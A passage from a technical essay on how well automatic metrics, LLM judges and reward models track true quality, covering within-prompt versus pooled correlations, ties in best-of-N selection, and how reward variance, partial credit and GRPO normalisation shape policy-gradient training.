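The last column applies the restriction-of-range formula, using a value of $k$ fitted to the first five metrics rather than measured. This single value accounts for all five drops to within about 0.02, so these metrics may be just as accurate among the ordinary systems. YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a human translation. Its correlation disappeared when the outliers were removed, although the formula predicts a fall to only about 0.65. With the outliers included, YiSi-2 had looked only slightly worse than BLEU.

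Outliers sometimes lower a metric's correlation instead of raising it. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one poor system too highly, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The higher figure would be misleading because the outlier exposed a real error in the metrics.

*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts that WMT has since moved from Pearson correlation to measures based on pairs of systems. This limits the effect of an outlier, because one outlier among 22 systems appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs, though those 21 are still easy to rank.

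All of this concerns whole systems, whereas best-of-N chooses between translations of one sentence. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested that directly. They used expert annotations in which a translation loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one, and they counted a translation as high-quality if it had no major errors. For English to German, they calculated Spearman correlations in three ways, using samples of equal size:

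| Metric | All translations pooled | Within one source | Within one source, high-quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

Agrawal and colleagues found low correlations among high-quality translations for every metric they tested. They suggest this is because these translations fall in a narrow range of quality and often tie. When two translations are equally good, no metric can put them in the right order.

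But a narrower range can't be the only cause. COMET, XCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM (a version of GEMBA that asks the language model to find errors) all have correlations of about 0.46 within one source, so a narrower range alone should have lowered them by about the same amount. Instead, they fell to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.37 respectively. The formula applies only loosely to averaged Spearman correlations, but these differences are large for metrics that started out nearly equal. GEMBA-MQM has a further weakness near the top of the quality range. It runs on GPT-4, and it often marked GPT-4's translations as error-free when human annotators had found errors.

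*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. Three language models translated ten passages from each of two works by the Greek physician Galen, and experts scored the 60 translations out of 100. For *On Mixtures*, a work of natural philosophy, the scores had a mean of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8. None of seven automatic metrics correlated significantly with the expert scores, with correlations from −0.10 to 0.13. For the other work, a book of drug recipes, the mean was 79.9 and the standard deviation 26.2, and the correlations were 0.85 for the metric BERTScore and 0.62 for COMET.

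Two recipe passages full of rare terms accounted for much of this spread. All three models translated them badly, averaging 34, compared with 91 for the other recipe passages. COMET penalized some of these failures only slightly. ChatGPT's version of one passage contained 13 critical errors and the experts gave it 0, but COMET gave it 73.3, not far below its average of 80.1 for *On Mixtures*.

Zainaldin and colleagues' data don't quite establish their conclusion that automatic metrics can't discriminate among good translations. The ratio of the two standard deviations is 0.18, so a metric with BERTScore's correlation of 0.85 on the recipes should have a correlation of only about 0.28 on *On Mixtures*, even if it is just as accurate there. With 30 translations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have found nothing significant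 whether or not the metrics can discriminate.

To find out whether scorers are especially weak among good outputs, one has to compare narrow scoring ranges with each other. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) did this for summaries, after an earlier study had found that metrics disagree when they rank high-scoring ones. It divided the scoring range for each document into three equal parts. On one dataset, the Kendall correlation between BERTScore and ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. The metrics therefore disagreed in every narrow range, not just at the top. These correlations measure only whether the metrics agree with each other, not whether they are right.

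In *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, Fomicheva and Specia (2019) divided 3,360 English translations at the median human score and found that all 20 metrics correlated more strongly with human scores in the better half. BLEU's correlation was 0.159 in the worse half and 0.462 in the better half. For Meteor, which also gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases, the figures were 0.313 and 0.514.

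Some of the good translations matched the human reference word for word, which guaranteed a correct score. Without them, BLEU's correlation in the better half was still 0.360. Fomicheva and Specia offer two explanations for why the metrics did worse on bad translations. Bad translations share few words with the reference, which gives the metrics little information for scoring them, and they contain many kinds of error whose seriousness is hard to compare. Human raters also judged them less consistently.

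This is good evidence against the idea that metrics always fail among good outputs, but it is limited as evidence about current systems. The translations date from 2016, so many in the better half would look poor today, and the metrics mostly matched words. Fomicheva and Specia also acknowledge that narrowing the range lowers every correlation, and their two halves may not have had the same spread. However, they got the same result with a second method that estimates the correlation around each point.

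The study also pooled translations of different sentences. A metric can do well on such a test by scoring a good translation of one sentence above a worse translation of another, which doesn't help in choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

### Mixing different prompts

For candidate $i$ of prompt $x$, write the score and the true quality as a prompt average plus a deviation:

$$
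s_{x,i}=\mu^s_x+\varepsilon^s_{x,i},
\qquad
q_{x,i}=\mu^q_x+\varepsilon^q_{x,i}.
$$

Within each prompt the deviations average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the covariance splits into two parts:

$$
\mathrm{Cov}(s,q)=\mathrm{Cov}(\mu^s,\mu^q)+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon^s,\varepsilon^q).
$$

Let $B_s$ and $B_q$ be the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that lie between prompts. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

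$$
r=\sqrt{B_sB_q}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_q)}\;r_{\text{within}}.
$$

Here $r$ is the global correlation over all outputs, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between prompt averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between deviations from those averages. Only the deviations affect best-of-N and GRPO.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the two parts on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model, one from that model with different standing instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5, the AI judge, scored each response from 0 to 100. Landesberg used reference scores from an earlier evaluation of the same responses to represent true quality.

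The global correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The formula then gives a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53, and the between-prompt term accounts for about 0.41 of the 0.47.

The judge's ability to compare responses to the same prompt added nothing to its global correlation. Replacing each score with the judge's average for that prompt would give a global correlation of $\sqrt{0.81}\times 0.53$, or about 0.48. This is slightly higher than the actual figure, even though a judge with those scores could only choose at random between responses to the same prompt.

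Translation researchers have built metrics like this on purpose. The 2024 WMT metrics competition included "sentinel" metrics, one of which uses only the source text. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains that this metric therefore gives every translation of a segment the same score. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) reports that experiments with sentinels showed that pooling all translations can make comparisons between metrics unfair.

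How translations are grouped can change how metrics compare. In the English–German figures from Agrawal and colleagues, XCOMET-XL leads BLEU by 0.51 when all translations are pooled but by only 0.16 when they are grouped by source. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that WMT usually grouped translations by source segment, but pooled them in 2021 and tried both methods, along with grouping by system, in 2022.

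#### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Correlation is only an indirect guide to how well best-of-N will work. Landesberg also measured *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge's choices achieve:

$$
\text{recovery}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{judge}}]-\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{random}}]}.
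$$

Recovery is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. Its *top-1 accuracy*, the share of prompts for which it chose the best response, was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four responses.

A simple model explains why recovery should be close to the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that scores and quality within a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and that quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$. A response that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected quality $\rho\tau z$ above the mean. If the highest of $N$ scores is on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, best-of-$N$ gains $\rho\tau m_N$ on average, while a perfect scorer would gain $\tau m_N$. Recovery is therefore $\rho$ for any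 $N$.

Landesberg's results for five more judges, on about 500 of the prompts, fit this well:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The global correlation overstates how useful each judge is for selection. But it ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who only wanted to know which of these judges to use would have made the same choice from the global correlation as from recovery. Five judges are too few to rely on this result, and these five are easy to rank because they differ greatly in quality.

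Two small experiments did not fit the pattern. When GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores, GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2%. A pilot with fresh samples from a single model, which is closer to how developers use best-of-N, gave a global correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2%. The pilot covered only 24 prompts, so its exact numbers are unreliable.

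Errors in the reference scores also lower recovery. If half the variation in those scores within a prompt were noise, even a judge that scored true quality perfectly would recover only about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of the apparent gain. GPT-5.2 recovers 69%, so such noise probably isn't the main reason for GPT-5's low figure.

Widening the range of response quality improves all of these figures. Landesberg's data included a deliberately unhelpful fifth response to each prompt. Adding it raised GPT-5's global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. Recovery is therefore informative only when the candidates resemble those the developer will choose from.

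The gap between global and within-prompt figures also depends on the task. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The global correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, so the global figure was much less misleading, but recovery was still only 30%.

Developers can even improve the global figure without improving selection. Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores with a function that never reverses their order. This raised the global correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

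### Ties from coarse scores

As a judge, GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 values. As a result, 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt got identical scores. Only 16% of pairs had identical reference scores, so most of the judge's ties were between responses that differed in quality. When several responses share the top score, best-of-N chooses among them at random.

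This problem barely changes a global correlation. Suppose a judge rounds its scores to the nearest 5, and the unrounded scores have a standard deviation of 15 over the whole dataset but only 2 within a prompt. Rounding reduces the global correlation by about half a per cent, yet it ties about 57% of the pairs within a prompt.

Ranking accuracy can also hide ties, depending on how one counts them. GPT-5 agreed with the reference scores on 67.6% of the pairs where neither had a tie. Agreement was 55.2% when Landesberg counted unresolved ties as half right.

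To see whether the judge could tell tied responses apart, Landesberg gave it 7,000 pairs and asked directly which response was better. The ties nearly vanished:

| Method | Ties | Recovery in best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The test set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated the recovery figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. GPT-5 had given equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often identify the better response, but the scoring format had discarded that information.

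Direct comparison didn't help in a stricter test with four candidates. Landesberg had judges compare every pair, which took six calls per prompt instead of the four needed for separate scoring. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scoring to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's figures are too far above its 21.0% in the main benchmark to be comparable with it. Still, the results are a reason to test the whole selection procedure before switching to comparisons.

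Another remedy for tied scores is to score each response several times and average the results. On a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top score in 99% of cases. Averaging five scores per response reduced this to 29%, but top-1 accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties improves accuracy only to the extent that the new score differences reflect quality.

### When global figures are the right ones

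A judge that is poor at choosing individual responses may still be good enough for comparing whole systems, because random errors shrink in an average. If a judge has a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, and two systems differ in average quality by 0.2 within-prompt standard deviations, the expected difference in the judge's scores is only $0.27\times 0.2$, or 0.054 standard deviations. Over 5,000 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02, so the judge would almost always identify the better system.

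Landesberg considers global agreement often appropriate for comparing models. When all systems answer the same prompts, the most direct check is whether the judge's average scores rank the systems correctly. Differences between prompts cancel out in this comparison, as they do in best-of-N. A correlation pooled over prompts is more relevant when the outputs being compared answer different prompts, such as when a company wants to find the weakest answers in a day's traffic.

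Averaging helps only with errors that don't favour a particular system. If a judge consistently overrates one system's style, adding prompts will make the wrong ranking more stable.

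## What does training take from a reward besides its ranking?

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but policy gradient training also uses the size of the gaps between them. Two scorers that rank every output identically can therefore train a model at very different speeds and even in different directions.

Take the simplest policy, which gives each output $y$ its own logit $\theta_y$ and turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(y)=e^{\theta_y}/\sum_z e^{\theta_z}$. Raising one logit takes probability from all the other outputs:

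$$
\frac{\partial \pi(z)}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(z)\bigl(\mathbb{1}[z=y]-\pi(y)\bigr).
$$

Policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average score $\bar r=\sum_z\pi(z)\,r(z)$. Multiplying the derivative by $r(z)$ and summing over $z$ gives the rate of change introduced earlier:

$$
\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr).
$$

The same derivative, with true quality $q$ in place of $r$, gives each logit's effect on average true quality $\bar q$. Combining the two shows how fast true quality improves:

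$$
\frac{d\bar q}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)\bigl(q(y)-\bar q\bigr).
$$

If there are $K$ equally likely outputs, this is $\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_q/K$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$ are their standard deviations. Early progress therefore depends on how well the scores track quality and how widely they spread, but ranking accuracy gives a developer information only about the first.

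### Three outputs by hand

Suppose a policy writes a poor output half the time, a fair one 30% of the time and an excellent one 20% of the time, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, so average quality is 0.35. If each score equals true quality, the excellent output's logit rises at a rate of $0.2\times(1-0.35)=0.13$ and the fair output's at $0.3\times(0.5-0.35)=0.045$, while the poor output's logit falls at $0.5\times0.35=0.175$. The table compares this scorer with three others.

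| Scorer | Scores (poor, fair, excellent) | Ranking accuracy | Logit rates (poor, fair, excellent) | Rate of true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0, 0.5, 1 | 100% | −0.175, 0.045, 0.130 | 0.050 |
| Bunched | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 100% | −0.0035, 0.0009, 0.0026 | 0.001 |
| Generous to fair outputs | 0, 0.9, 1 | 100% | −0.235, 0.129, 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Misranking | 0.1, 0, 1 | 67% | −0.075, −0.075, 0.150 | 0.029 |

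The bunched scorer ranks every pair correctly, but the gaps between its scores are a fiftieth of the true ones, so it trains the policy 50 times more slowly. The misranking scorer gets one pair in three wrong but still improves true quality about 30 times as fast as the bunched one.

Training starts fastest with the generous scorer because it moves probability away from the poor output most quickly. However, it raises the fair output's logit faster than the excellent output's, which can cause problems later.

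With a KL penalty, the size of the gaps also affects where training ends up, because of exponential tilting. At $\beta=0.05$, using true quality as the reward favours the excellent output over the poor one by a factor of $e^{20}$, so the trained policy produces almost nothing else. Using the bunched scorer favours it by a factor of only $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, and average quality stops at 0.41 however long training lasts.

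### Low reward variance and slow training

For one prompt, the reward variance is

$$
\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\bigr]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\bigr],
$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the policy. The second form shows that it measures the typical gap between two outputs that the policy is likely to write.

For the softmax policy above, the squared length of the gradient is $\sum_y\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. Since $\pi(y)^2$ is never larger than $\pi(y)$, it can't exceed the reward variance. So if the variance is close to zero, the training objective is nearly flat around the current policy, whether or not the ranking is right.

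A flat start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out for models that generate text token by token. They show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient. The time needed to raise any average reward by a fixed amount, including average true quality, is then at least proportional to

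$$
\bigl(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\bigr)^{-1/3}.
$$

Because of the cube root, this constraint is weak except in extreme cases. Halving the variance raises the minimum time by only 26%, and raising it tenfold takes a thousandfold reduction. The result is also only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The constant in the bound isn't strictly fixed either, because it depends on how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this response could in theory grow during training and offset the low variance.

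Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it much faster. The accurate model, like the bunched scorer, ranks every output correctly but squeezes all its scores into a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives 1 to a single good output and scores close to zero to everything else, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, the inaccurate model's ranking accuracy can be as low as 0.2%.

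The inaccurate model is right about the output it scores highest, so it resembles scorer B, the earlier example that ordered only the top tenth correctly. Its guaranteed training time also grows in proportion to $1/\pi_0(y)$ for that output. Any particular long response has a tiny probability under a language model, so developers can learn little about real training times from the guarantee. The firmer lesson from Razin and colleagues' theorem is that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to very slow training.

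A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, suppose two reward models each give 1 to a different good output and −1 to everything else. If the policy writes the first model's preferred output 30% of the time, that model has a reward variance of $4\times0.3\times0.7=0.84$. If it writes the other good output once in 10,000 samples, the second model has a variance of 0.0004. The first model trains this policy quickly, and the second hardly trains it at all. For a policy with the two probabilities swapped, the second model is the better choice.

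### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the reference scorer. They used its preferences to train five reward models that differed only in their training pairs. The share of pairs taken from the starting policy's own outputs was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many models.

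A sixth reward, designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, uses ArmoRM's scores but multiplies them by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This keeps the order of outputs for every prompt but leaves almost no gap between their scores on that half.

The rewards were each divided by their standard deviation over 5,000 outputs from 500 prompts to put them on a common scale. Each reward then has a total variance of 1, so its reward variance is roughly the share of this total that lies within prompts.

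| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even ArmoRM has a fairly low reward variance, because about three quarters of its spread separates prompts from each other.

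The perfectly accurate reward with low variance produced less true improvement than some less accurate ones. After one epoch, which covered half the training prompts, the rank correlations in the paper fit only one order of true improvement, from most to least: the 50%, 75%, 100% and 25% models, the perfectly accurate reward, and the 0% model. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, although ArmoRM was also the measure of success. By the formula above, this can happen if the learned model's wider spread outweighs its weaker correlation with true quality.

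Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, true improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.940. (The accuracy in this average covers both the policy's own outputs and the UltraFeedback pairs.)

The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the artificial sixth reward. Among the five learned reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so both predict improvement about equally well. Only the artificial reward separates the two, because it barely varies across outputs on half the prompts. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other shrinking factors and other shares of prompts, but these all use the same construction. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can fail as a guide, but not how often it fails for reward models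 that people actually train.

With only six rewards, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Four repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results for true improvement:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and true gain | On-policy accuracy and true gain | Both combined and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
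| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different reference scorer | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different reward scaling | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance reliably predicts how fast the *training reward* rises. It predicts true improvement much less well, because a policy can make fast progress on a score that only loosely tracks quality. The combined measure does best in every row, as expected if both variance and correlation matter. A plain average is a crude way to combine them, though.

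The advantage of a high-variance reward also tends to be temporary. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, true quality levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate rewards reached the same true quality with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. So the case for preferring a less accurate reward with more variance applies mainly to short training runs.

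In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. For Llama-3.2-1B with basic fine-tuning, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest true gain, 0.320, compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the others. For the official instruction-tuned version of that model, it produced the smallest gain, 0.097, compared with 0.124 for the best reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies tested, and training with it always increased the reward being trained on the most. It never produced the largest true gain, because it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs.

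None of this carries over to best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal, however small the gaps between its scores.

### Rescaling the reward within a group

Multiplying all the scores by a large number doesn't necessarily fix slow training caused by small gaps. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, and the trends didn't change. They point out that when the true gradient is tiny, random sampling noise can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores also enlarges the noise. Their optimiser, Adam, already adjusts its step size to the recent size of the gradients, which probably also limits the effect of a constant factor.

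GRPO's normalisation uses a different factor for each prompt. In its usual form, it replaces each reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ outputs with

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.
$$

Adding a constant to all the scores in the group, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves $A_i$ unchanged. For a group with one output of each kind from the three-output example, true quality and the bunched scorer both give $A_i$ values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the fiftyfold difference in speed disappears.

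GRPO would also change the effect of the artificial reward in the Pythia experiment. On each prompt, that reward differs from ArmoRM only by a constant factor, which GRPO removes. The main experiments used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs for the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models but not with the artificial one, so nobody has tested whether the artificial reward would work better under GRPO. In the GRPO runs with Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest true gain. It had also been narrowly ahead with RLOO, so this is only weak evidence that variance matters less under GRPO.

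Normalisation keeps the *relative* gaps within a group. The scorer that is generous to fair outputs gives −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82 for the same three outputs, so it rewards the fair output almost as much as the excellent one. In a group of two, however, the better output gets 1 and the worse one −1 whatever the gap, so training uses only their order.

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when the outputs are about equally good. Suppose four outputs score 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699, differing only through noise in the scorer. GRPO turns these scores into 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, exactly as it would for scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A scorer with low variance can therefore be a poor reward under GRPO if its small gaps are less reliable than large ones would be.

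If every output in a group gets the same score, all the differences from the mean are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. No rescaling can fix that. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a complete tie is

$$
p^G+(1-p)^G.
$$

For a task that the policy solves 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success and so provide no signal. The same share provides no signal when the policy solves the task 99% of the time, because every output in those groups succeeds. AI judges that use only a few distinct scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's tests, add ties between outputs that differ in quality.

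In the mixed groups, normalisation gives rare successes more weight. A single success in a group of eight gets $A=2.65$, while each success gets $A=1$ if half the group succeeds. So GRPO learns a lot from an unusual success, provided the policy produces one.

A graded score can break ties that a pass-or-fail reward leaves. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, used GRPO to train a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model used to produce the answer. Half of the reward was for correctness, and the other half was a score for the quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate. On code problems with Qwen2.5-7B, training with this reward reached 54.9%, compared with 52.3% for correctness alone, and it also did better on average with the other two model families. The quality score can separate pieces of reasoning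 that all lead to correct answers, but it also adds information about the reasoning, so the gain may have little to do with ties.

### When a worse metric is a better reward

So far, errors in the scores have been a price that training may pay for wider gaps. Shang and colleagues show that an error can itself speed up learning. They sort reward errors by their effect on the rise in true quality:

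- Harmful errors lead the policy to poor outputs or slow its progress towards good ones.
- Benign errors, such as the wrong scores for below-average or very unlikely outputs described earlier, make almost no difference.
- Beneficial errors raise true quality faster than the true reward would.

The guarantee for unlikely outputs weakens quickly as training continues. Shang and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only on a rare set of outputs produce policies that stay close for a time $T$, provided the set's starting probability is small enough. In their bound, the permitted probability shrinks in proportion to $e^{-10T}$ for outputs with features of length 1, so each extra unit of training time divides it by about 22,000. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it guarantees little about rare errors in long runs.

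Their example of a beneficial error has five possible outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The starting policy writes the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time, and each bad one 15% of the time, so its average true reward is zero.

With the true rewards, the best output's logit rises at $0.05\times1=0.05$, but the mediocre output's rises at $0.5\times0.8=0.40$, eight times as fast. What happens to an output's probability depends on how its logit moves compared with the others. If $a(y)$ is the rate of change of the logit, then

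$$
\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\Bigl(a(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)\,a(z)\Bigr).
$$

The weighted average of the logit rates here is 0.135, which is higher than the best output's rate of 0.05. The best output therefore loses probability at the start, even though it has the highest score and the scorer makes no mistakes.

The policy then gets stuck because, as it concentrates on the mediocre output, its average reward approaches 0.8 and the best output's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Once the best output's probability falls to 1%, its logit rises at a rate of only about 0.002.

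Now suppose the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, which lowers the average reward to −0.9. The best output's logit rises at $0.05\times1.9=0.095$ and the mediocre output's falls at 0.05, so the best output gains probability from the start. In a numerical solution of the equations, it reaches 90% after about 15 units of time. When training uses the true rewards, its probability has fallen to about 1% by then, and the average true reward is around 0.75.

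For much of that time, however, the true rewards give better results. After eight units, the average true reward is about 0.7 with the accurate scorer and only 0.1 with the scorer that marks down the mediocre output. The error helps only if the developer trains for long enough and cares about the difference between 0.8 and 1.

Marking the mediocre output down to the same score as the bad ones makes the scorer a worse metric. Its ranking accuracy drops from 100% to 79%, counting ties as half right. But it becomes a better reward for reaching the best output, the reverse of the bunched scorer, which was an excellent metric and a poor reward.

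Reward variance at the start of training doesn't predict this result either. It is 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the erroneous ones, so it would have favoured the true rewards, which worked less well. Shang and colleagues explain that the true rewards cause trouble later, when the policy concentrates on the mediocre output and the variance collapses.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output's starting probability, $p$, is low enough. If the mediocre output's reward is lowered, the time needed grows at most like $1/p$. With the true rewards, it grows at least like $1/p^{14/13}$. Because these exponents are close, the proof alone guarantees a large gap only when $p$ is very small. The gap in the five-output example is much wider than one would expect from the exponents. They also found the stalling in simulations that sampled outputs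 instead of using exact gradients.

The proof assumes that raising one output's logit has no direct effect on another's, but in a real language model, outputs share parameters. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar, learning to write the mediocre one can also make the best one more likely, so lowering the mediocre one's reward may do harm. Shang and colleagues show that when the two are extremely similar, the policy may even need the reward for the mediocre output to reach the best one. If learning the two outputs moves the parameters in opposite directions, the stalling gets worse.

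### Partial credit

The same problem comes up when developers decide whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues tested this on prompts with two added instructions. For one pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using either partial credit, which gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, or all-or-nothing credit, which gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

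When one instruction was much easier for the starting model than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while all-or-nothing credit could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

A hypothetical group shows how this can happen. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 responses per prompt from Qwen3-1.7B. Suppose that one follows both instructions, 48 follow only the easy one and 47 follow neither. After normalisation, the two schemes treat them very differently:

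| Response | Number in group | Partial credit | All-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both | 1 | 2.84 | 9.75 |
| Follows only the easy one | 48 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Follows neither | 47 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

Under partial credit, the 48 half-correct responses together get a positive weight of 44, far more than the single correct response gets. Under all-or-nothing credit, only the correct response gets a positive weight. But if no response follows both instructions, all-or-nothing credit gives all 96 responses a zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each response has a 0.1% chance of following both, this happens in 91% of groups.

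All-or-nothing credit showed the same weakness in the experiments. In the main setting, with Qwen3-1.7B, it taught the model both instructions in only about half the runs. In the other half, the model learned neither, which is worse than learning only the easy one. A run succeeded if the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses during training.

Partial credit can still work when one instruction is much easier than the other at the start, and with other pairs like this, Qwen3-1.7B learned both instructions quickly. All-or-nothing credit also worked for some of these pairs but failed for others, often because the model almost never followed both instructions at first. Shang and colleagues chose pairs that showed representative behaviour, so we can't tell from their results how common each outcome is.

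Partial credit is often a more informative metric than all-or-nothing credit, because it separates a model that follows one of two instructions from a model that follows neither. As a reward, it makes most sense when fully correct answers are too rare for the model to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on such cases, in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing credit worked better than using all-or-nothing credit from the start.

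## When does stronger optimisation of a scorer lower true quality?

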